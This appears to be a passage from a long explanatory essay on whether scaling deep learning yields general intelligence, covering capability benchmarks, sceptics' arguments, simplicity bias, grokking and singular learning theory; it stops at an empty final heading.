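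By November 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, finds that doubling times change by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

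Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, including architectural drawings, graphic design and video animation. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index began in October 2025 and 16.1% by the following July, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.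 Scores have risen this quickly on few other benchmarks of practical work, but the model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

Results from inside companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

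In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right about the overestimate, since OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, not 27 hours. But their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so AI's performance on real work is also improving quickly, though from a lower starting point.

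### Scale and method changed together

None of these results isolates the effect of scaling, because developers changed their training methods as well as the amount of parameters, data and computation. DeepSeek's gains on competition mathematics, for instance, came from reinforcement learning, not from a larger network.

The timing of the acceleration also suggests that methods mattered. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, predicted that the faster growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

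METR also studied Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI helping Anthropic's researchers. Computation may still have been essential to the progress, since the finding concerns only why it sped up. The record up to late 2026 therefore supports a broader claim than the four premises, that deep learning keeps producing more general systems when developers increase computation and keep improving their methods.

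AI's longer history supports this broader claim too. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into words. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that across the field, general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to copy human reasoning by hand, a pattern he called the "bitter lesson". Several prominent sceptics of scaling could accept this lesson, because it favours learning over hand-written rules without favouring language models over other systems that learn.

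### Why some researchers expect scaling to fall short

Yann LeCun objects to what language models predict and how they learn. He wants one system that learns an abstract model of the world from sights, sounds and words, and another that acts and learns from the consequences. An agent with such a model could simulate actions before choosing one. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind, moved unfamiliar objects on command. But so far, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks, so there is much less evidence for LeCun's alternative than for the models he criticises.

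Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and expects the next advances to come from research, "just with big computers". He is concerned that models generalise poorly and need too much experience. Driving is a good example. A writer at Transformer learned to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years seeing and moving, and also has whatever evolution supplied. But a model that needs vast experience for each new skill would lack an important part of generality, even if it had a very low loss on familiar text.

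Gary Marcus expects general intelligence to need deep learning combined with something else, and has long favoured systems that also manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises METR's tasks but objects to using human completion time as the measure of difficulty and a 50% success rate as the standard. In spring 2025 he also dismissed a prediction, then circulating online, that AI would within 12 months do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. OpenAI's 23% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 suggests that he was right about the date, but the rise to 46% by October suggests that the prediction may have been mainly too early.

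Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In a survey for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The sample had 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to van der Weij. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, but the survey's wording covers all current AI approaches.

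The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, but weaker evidence about scaling as developers practise it now. AAAI published it in March 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was only starting to spread. Later progress could suggest that the majority, who answered "unlikely", were too pessimistic, but only if that training counts as more scaling rather than a new approach.

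Scott Alexander argues that even if the sceptics are right about scaling, they could be wrong to expect a long wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the time already passed is the best guide to the time remaining. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so the median wait for the next such advance is another nine years. His figures fit a formula in which the chance of still waiting after t more years, when T have already passed, is T/(T + t). With T = 9 and t = 3 this is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance that large has a 25% chance of coming within about five years.

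Alexander also expects a new method to catch up quickly. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the computers now exist. His expectation is plausible for a method that trains on stored data or in simulation. Those computers would help less if the method had to learn by acting in the physical world, where extra computers don't make events happen faster.

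The estimate depends on which past advances count as comparable and, more importantly, on the assumption that only one more is missing. LeCun's position comes close to that assumption, because he already has a candidate for the missing advance, and it is a form of deep learning. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks many ideas are still missing, would expect a series of such waits.

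## Why does gradient descent find solutions that generalise?

A network can lower its training loss by storing examples or by learning the rule behind them. If networks mostly stored examples, scaling them up would let them store more but wouldn't produce anything like general intelligence. Classical statistics gives some reason to expect networks to memorise, because a model with many more parameters than data points can usually fit the noise in its data as easily as the pattern.

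In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on labelled photographs, and it did well on new ones. Then they replaced the labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled a lorry, and trained the same network in the same way. It learned nearly all the random labels, which it could do only by memorising them. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the real labels too, yet when trained on those it generalised to new photographs.

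One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

### An ideal learner that prefers short programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner with this preference. To predict the next bit of a sequence, Solomonoff induction goes through three steps:

1. Give every possible program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
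2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose there are only three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 000000… |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 010101… |
| Print 0101, then only 1s | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010111… |

The data so far are 0101. The first program had the largest weight, but the second bit rules it out. The other two fit, with weights of 4/32 and 1/32, so the learner assigns a probability of 80% to the next bit being 0 and 20% to it being 1. If it is 0, only the alternating program remains.

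*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the guarantee that makes the method attractive. On a sequence of any length, the method's total loss exceeds that of any rival program by at most a constant that depends on the rival's weight. For the 3-bit program, the constant is −ln(1/8), or about 2.1. If the sequence alternates forever, the method makes a few poor predictions early on and almost none later.

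Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computer can run Solomonoff induction in full. Suppose a computable predictor could eventually learn every pattern that a program can produce. We could then construct a sequence it never learns by running it at each step and choosing the bit it gives the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence, which contradicts the assumption. Solomonoff induction avoids the contradiction only because it isn't computable, and even its known approximations take exponential time.

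### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that gradient descent also tends to arrive at simple programs that explain the data, though not by listing programs and discarding them. This would explain the experiment with random labels. A fairly short program can sort real photographs, because cats have pointed ears and whiskers, but matching photographs to random labels requires a long table.

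Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs. A logic gate that combines two bits is one such piece. The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took in every input at once could be a lookup table. His claim is about what training adds, since any network is already a program in the trivial sense that it runs on a computer. He compares the untrained network to a reconfigurable chip, a grid of generic parts that an engineer can set up as many different circuits.

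Researchers have found structure of this kind in networks that do realistic tasks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a unit that responds to dogs' heads back to units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its parts, so the same edge detectors help it recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

### From memorising sums to computing them

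Furman's main example is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks may get all the training sums right early and sums they weren't trained on only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one of these networks. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.

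The trained network places the numbers around several circles. On one of them, each number lies 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6°, beyond the number before it. The network adds 60 and 70 like this:

1. It converts 60 to an angle of 156.1° and 70 to an angle of 242.1°, leaving out whole turns. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines them with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Here that gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786. A similar rule gives the sine, and together they specify an angle of 38.2°.
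3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°. The angle for 17 is exactly 38.2°, so 17 gets the maximum score of 1.

One circle is not enough, because the wrong answer 25 lies only 3.2° from 17 on this circle and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses four more circles, with steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the circle with steps of 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

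This account is better supported than most claims about the inside of a network. Nanda and colleagues tested it by interfering with the network. When they removed every component of its output except those for the five circles, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the network that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

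The change was also less sudden than it looked from the test scores. The trigonometric circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new sums jumped. The circuit's effect appeared in the test results only when training removed what remained of the memorised answers, between roughly 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

Both solutions fitted the training pairs, so the data alone can't explain the switch. The researchers had used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The trigonometric circuit can fit the pairs with smaller parameters than the memorised table, and without weight decay or a similar pressure the networks never switched. In a simulation for *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), the training loss was exactly zero throughout, and pressure towards smaller parameters was enough to produce the circles and correct answers to new sums after about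 1,000 steps.

It is less obvious why networks with small parameters should implement simple programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, have unlimited memory and store each parameter with fixed precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. As K grows, the smallest total parameter size of a network that computes the function approaches K/log₂K, in suitable units. The logarithm appears because the positions of the non-zero parameters store information. Specifying one position among n takes about log₂n bits, so n non-zero parameters can hold about n log₂n bits of program.

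Musat's theorem describes the best possible network, but gradient descent may stop at a worse one. The existence of a good solution also doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work had shown that the circles can represent the task, but not why training should discover them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums.

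### What networks can represent

Furman also argues from what networks can represent with a practical number of units. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function as closely as we like, given enough units. For an arbitrary function, though, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A table of its values that distinguishes ten levels of each input has 100 entries for two inputs. For a hundred inputs it has 10¹⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a photograph can have a million inputs.

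Other theorems show that a cleverer design can't avoid this growth for arbitrary smooth functions. Since real networks do recognise photographs, the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary. Furman suggests these functions are special because they can be built up in steps. If a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can solve a problem, a reasonably small network can represent the solution.

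Results on depth support the idea. Two units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. Applying the function to its own output gives two tents, then four, and after 20 applications in total the graph has 2²⁰, or about a million, straight pieces. A 20-layer network needs only 40 units for this, while a one-layer network needs about a million because each unit can add only one bend.

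The sawtooth is an artificial example, and Furman accepts that nobody has definitively proved that ordinary tasks have this stepwise structure. The theorems also cover only which functions a network can represent. A deep network that can represent a short program can also represent a great many bad solutions, so the argument still needs a mechanism that steers training towards the good ones.

### Simple functions take up more room

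Lucius Bushnaq suggests a possible answer in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob. Suppose all programs must be exactly 10 bits long. The 3-bit program from the table can be padded with any 7 further bits, so it has 2⁷ = 128 versions. The 5-bit program has only 2⁵ = 32. If we pick a 10-bit program at random, we are four times as likely to get a version of the 3-bit program as of the 5-bit one. This is the same ratio as in Solomonoff's weights, even though we didn't build in a preference for short programs.

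Bushnaq thinks something similar holds for networks. A simple function needs only some of the parameters to have particular values, which leaves the others free to vary. Many more parameter settings therefore produce it than produce a complex function, and training is more likely to end at one of them. Singular learning theory measures this freedom with a quantity called the learning coefficient. Bushnaq calls the result a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction, and describes his account as a simplified toy story.

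*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in networks learning rules that take seven bits and return one bit. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. That leaves 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, rules that fit the training data perfectly and differ on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than chance on those inputs.

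The researchers first set an untrained network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They estimated each rule's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a particular rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), but the number of rules grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel. For example, adding 10 bits of complexity gives about 1,000 times as many rules, each about 1,000 times less likely. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complicated one, whereas a randomly chosen rule is almost certain to be complicated.

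Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. These networks fitted the training data equally well but did much worse on new inputs when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. Fully connected networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects followed the same pattern, though they were too large for the full calculation.

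Even the weakened bias made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this was too little to offset the growth in the number of complicated ones. So Bushnaq's observation that simple functions take up more room doesn't explain generalisation by itself. The bias also has to be strong enough, and Musat's preliminary work suggests that common ways of drawing parameters at random probably don't reproduce Solomonoff's weights in general.

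Hänni and Vaintrob raise a different problem in the discussion with Bushnaq, who agrees with them. Gradient descent moves by small steps from its starting point, so it may never reach a simple solution if no gradual path leads there. Mingard and colleagues found that random sampling predicted the main features of what SGD learned in their small system. But they expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training procedure adds, and their experiment provides little evidence about those.

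### Are the clean examples only toys?

A one-layer network that does one kind of sum is much simpler than a language model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

Similar machinery occurs in larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They appear to add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as the small network does. Deleting the helix from a model's internal state harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole representation of the number.

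Other researchers had concluded that the same three models add using rules of thumb. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that there is still no unified account of arithmetic in language models. The helix also explained some other tasks less well, including division and multiplication by 1.5. So the trigonometric circuit was not unique to one small network, but researchers have not shown that large models work this cleanly throughout.

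Furman replies that a network may look messy only because researchers are using the wrong tools, as neuroscientists would be if they studied a computer chip one transistor at a time. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) supports him. Researchers had thought that networks use a more complicated method for multiplication modulo a prime than for addition. The paper shows that the method becomes clear when it is analysed with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

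For example, on a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, the trick for multiplying them is to add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7.

Still, one could use Furman's reply to excuse any failure to find a program. The reply is much more convincing where somebody later finds the hidden structure than where nobody has.

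### Is "program synthesis" just curve fitting?

A commenter on Furman's essay who had done a PhD in a program synthesis lab saw little in it beyond the old observation that programs are elaborate curves. Furman answered that fitting a polynomial is not a search for programs in any interesting sense, because choosing polynomials already fixes the form of the answer. Deep networks can express almost any efficient computation, and it is surprising that training finds good answers in such a large space. When the commenter asked who would disagree, Furman said that many people still describe language models as shallow pattern-matchers.

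Another commenter asked whether Furman meant simple functions rather than simple programs, since all networks of one design have the same number of parameters and are therefore equally long as programs. Furman replied that there is a level between the parameters and the function, which he calls the effective program. A memorised table of all 12,769 sums and the trigonometric circuit compute the same function in different ways, and further training would change them differently.

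This distinction is real, but it doesn't yet have a precise definition. If we smoothly change the parameters of a network that memorises into those of one that calculates, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Until someone defines the distinction, researchers can test only narrower parts of the hypothesis, such as the prediction that weakening simplicity bias will harm generalisation on simple tasks. Mingard and colleagues confirmed that prediction, but a critic who prefers to describe networks as curves rather than programs could also accept their result.

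### Does simple mean general?

What counts as simple depends on the language the programs are written in. If another language made the alternating program 5 bits long and its rival 3 bits, the learner in the earlier example would assign 80% probability to 1 rather than to 0. More data would soon correct the mistake, but with little data the choice of language can decide the answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that researchers often give the name "simplicity" to some mathematical property, such as small parameters, and then treat the name as a reason to trust it. A preference for simplicity helps only if the world is simple in the same sense.

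Simple solutions can also be shortcuts. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background" is a simpler rule than anything about cows, but it fails when a cow is on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust very simple solutions to problems as hard as vision, which took evolution millions of years. More varied training data would rule out this shortcut by including cows on beaches. Scaling the data is therefore part of the answer, and simplicity bias alone can't guarantee generality.

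A simple program also doesn't have to resemble a mind. The trigonometric circuit correctly solves every addition problem in its modulus, including thousands it never saw in training, but it can do nothing else. Simplicity bias supports the premise that networks reach a lower loss by capturing structure, but it doesn't settle whether capturing enough structure would produce general intelligence.

A bias towards short programs might favour something more mind-like. On Buckner's account, a mind's abilities cluster because they share a mechanism, and one mechanism that serves eight abilities can take less space to describe than eight separate ones. The reused edge detectors in InceptionV1 are a modest example. Nobody has shown that the same bias produces a shared mechanism for memory, abstract relations and planning, and it could do so only if the training data required all of them.

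## What does singular learning theory explain about training?

Bushnaq's idea that simple functions take up more room among a network's possible parameter settings is only a sketch without a way to measure that room. Singular learning theory (SLT) provides one. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing the theory for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

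Networks are models of this kind. A very small one might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. It computes y = 6x whether (w₁, w₂) is (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−6, −1). Larger networks allow similar changes, as well as others that leave the function the same. Two units can be swapped along with their connections, and if the next layer multiplies a unit's output by zero, the parameters feeding into that unit can take any values.

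Classical statistics mostly assumes that every parameter setting gives different behaviour and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the best setting, like a bowl. Statisticians call models that meet these assumptions regular and all others singular. If x is always 1 and y is always 0 in the data for the two-parameter network, the loss is (w₁w₂)². This is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the lowest points form two straight lines that cross at the origin, which is a singularity. In a large network, the lowest points can form connected sheets of many dimensions that meet at sharp edges and corners.

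### Measuring the room around a solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from one solution and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of these settings, usually in proportion to a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. With a lower λ, the volume of parameters within the tolerance shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is simpler.

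For the loss w², a setting is within the tolerance if w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For (w₁w₂)², consider the square in which both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The product w₁w₂ must be smaller in size than √ε, and a little calculus gives the share of the square that qualifies:

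√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The power of ε is again 1/2, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters. The logarithm appears because the strip of good settings around each line widens towards the crossing. A second number, the multiplicity m, accounts for the logarithm. It is 2 here and 1 in the simpler cases.

| Loss | λ | Share of settings within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
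| w⁴ | 1/4 | 10% | 3.2% |
| w₁² + w₂² (a bowl) | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| (w₁w₂)² (crossing lines) | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to it, so we can read λ as half an effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues show that λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when we halve an already small tolerance.

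λ does not measure how steep the landscape is. The loss 100w² rises much faster than w², but it has the same λ, because steepness changes the constant c and not the exponent. For this reason Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing simple solutions as broad basins.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's central result concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts by spreading weight over all the parameter settings. After each example, it multiplies the weight of every setting by the probability that the setting gave to the example. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, resembles the weighted vote in Solomonoff induction, with parameter settings in place of programs.

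The free energy F of a region of settings is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight, so the posterior concentrates where F is lowest. For a large number of examples, n, Watanabe proved that

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss of the best setting in the region, so nL is its total loss on the data. The second term, λ log n, is a penalty for complexity, and a rough argument shows where it comes from. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is 1/n higher than the best has lost only a factor of e in weight relative to it, while settings much worse than that have lost nearly all their weight. The settings that still have significant weight therefore fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

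The two terms grow at different rates, and this can produce a sudden change. Suppose solution A is simple, while solution B has a loss lower by 0.02 and a λ higher by 50. B has the lower free energy once

0.02n > 50 ln n

which happens at about 25,000 examples. At 20,000 examples, B's better fit is worth 400 and its complexity costs 495. At 30,000 the figures are 600 and 515. Free energy is a logarithm, so the posterior moves abruptly. It still favours A by about 560 to 1 at 25,000 examples, but at 26,000 it favours B by more than 100,000 to 1. Watanabe's followers call this a phase change, after the abrupt freezing of water at a particular temperature. The exact point depends on the terms we have left out, and a constant difference of 50 between the two solutions would move it by nearly 3,000 examples.

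This formula explains how a learner with far more parameters than data can avoid fitting the noise. When data are scarce, the posterior favours a complicated solution, which has a higher λ, only if its loss is much lower. If two solutions have the same loss, it favours the one with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to work out which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours. The memorised table and the trigonometric circuit for modular addition are two such algorithms. The formula also shows how an ability could appear suddenly without a sudden change in the data.

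### Estimating λ in a real network

Mathematicians know the exact λ of only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each new model generally needs its own analysis. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ by disturbing a trained network and watching how much worse it becomes:

1. Start at the trained parameters and record the loss.
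2. Take many small steps. Each one combines the downhill slope on a random batch of data, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at the start, and multiply by n/ln n.

For example, with 10,000 data points the multiplier is 1,086. If the average loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05, the estimate is 54.

The two one-parameter losses show why the method works. The noise makes the sampler visit each setting with probability proportional to e^(−k × loss), where k is the multiplier. For the loss w², the average loss is then 1/(2k), and multiplying by k gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4k), which gives 1/4. The pull back towards the start is there only to keep the sampler from moving to another solution.

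Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step between layers and have known true values of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. ResNet18, an image classifier, has no known true value, so its estimates are useful mainly for comparison with one another. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The settings that gave higher accuracy on new images also gave lower estimates of λ. Training loss could not show this difference because it reached zero in most cases. The result is some evidence that SGD, which was used to train these networks, also favours solutions with low λ, though Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover SGD.

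### A phase change in a very small network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) checked the free energy formula in a network simple enough for exact calculation. The network must compress six input numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

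The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free (two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one offset), and each adds 1/2 to λ. Chen and colleagues used the formula to predict that the posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. They sampled from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and saw the change between 600 and 700. The result is impressive because Watanabe proved the formula only for the limit of unlimited data.

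SGD behaved similarly in some respects. In 400 runs, the loss stayed level for long periods at values that matched the known polygon solutions, and solutions with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest change in the posterior. They suggest that two solutions may be far apart or separated by a region of high loss. This can stop SGD, because it moves in small steps, but it doesn't stop a Bayesian learner from shifting probability from one solution to the other.

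They therefore propose a weaker connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which says that every sudden change during SGD has a counterpart in the posterior, but not the other way round. Their analysis supported this for most of the changes they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis holds, researchers can use the formula only to work out which changes are possible, and they have to run the training to find out which ones happen.

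### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used λ to divide training into stages without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, estimated λ throughout, and placed a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. They examined what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

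| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts called induction heads formed and completed a circuit |

An induction head lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has already mentioned "Mr Pettigrew", the model can predict "Pettigrew" when "Mr" appears again, even if the name was not in its training data. The researchers found no changes in a fifth and final stage.

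They also trained a model with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and always guess close to zero. By step 40,000, it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final layers shrank to zero during this period, which may partly explain a striking fall in λ.

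Retraining both models from different random starting points produced similar stages. In the second model, standard measures of curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between stages. These results are good evidence that λ reflects real changes inside a network, sometimes before researchers know what to look for. They don't show that λ causes the changes, despite the word "drives" in the paper's title. Hoogland and colleagues call for further work to establish a causal connection.

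The falls in λ are also hard to explain with the theory. In the usual phase change, the posterior moves to a solution with lower loss and higher λ. But the language model's λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the other model's fell for most of its training. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, so the formula allows λ to fall. However, Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical explanation is an open problem.

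### From whole networks to their parts

A single λ can show that something has changed, but not which part of the network changed or which data caused it. To identify these, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use a quantity called a susceptibility. Suppose we add slightly more computer code to the training mixture. The susceptibility of a part of the network measures how much this would change the increase in loss caused by disturbing that part. That increase is closely related to the part's own λ.

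Baker and colleagues prove that researchers can calculate, without retraining the network, how part of it would respond to a different data mixture. They measure how the loss on the ordinary data varies with the difference in loss between the two mixtures as the sampler disturbs that part. The same calculation works for a single token. If disturbances that make a token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss, the part probably helps to predict that token. If they tend to lower the overall loss, that suggests the part helps to suppress the token.

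They applied this to a 3-million-parameter transformer of the same design as Hoogland and colleagues' language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. The method separated the induction heads from other heads, in agreement with earlier work, but the signal was small. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation across the first layer's heads and 99% across the second's, so the heads responded almost identically and the useful differences were in the remaining variation.

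Later work found much more detail. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) maps 780,000 susceptibility measurements from a model with 14 million parameters and identifies responses to hundreds of patterns, including the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code syntax. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion parameters. These are only candidates because a cluster of similar measurements does not yet explain what the network does.

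### The largest models so far

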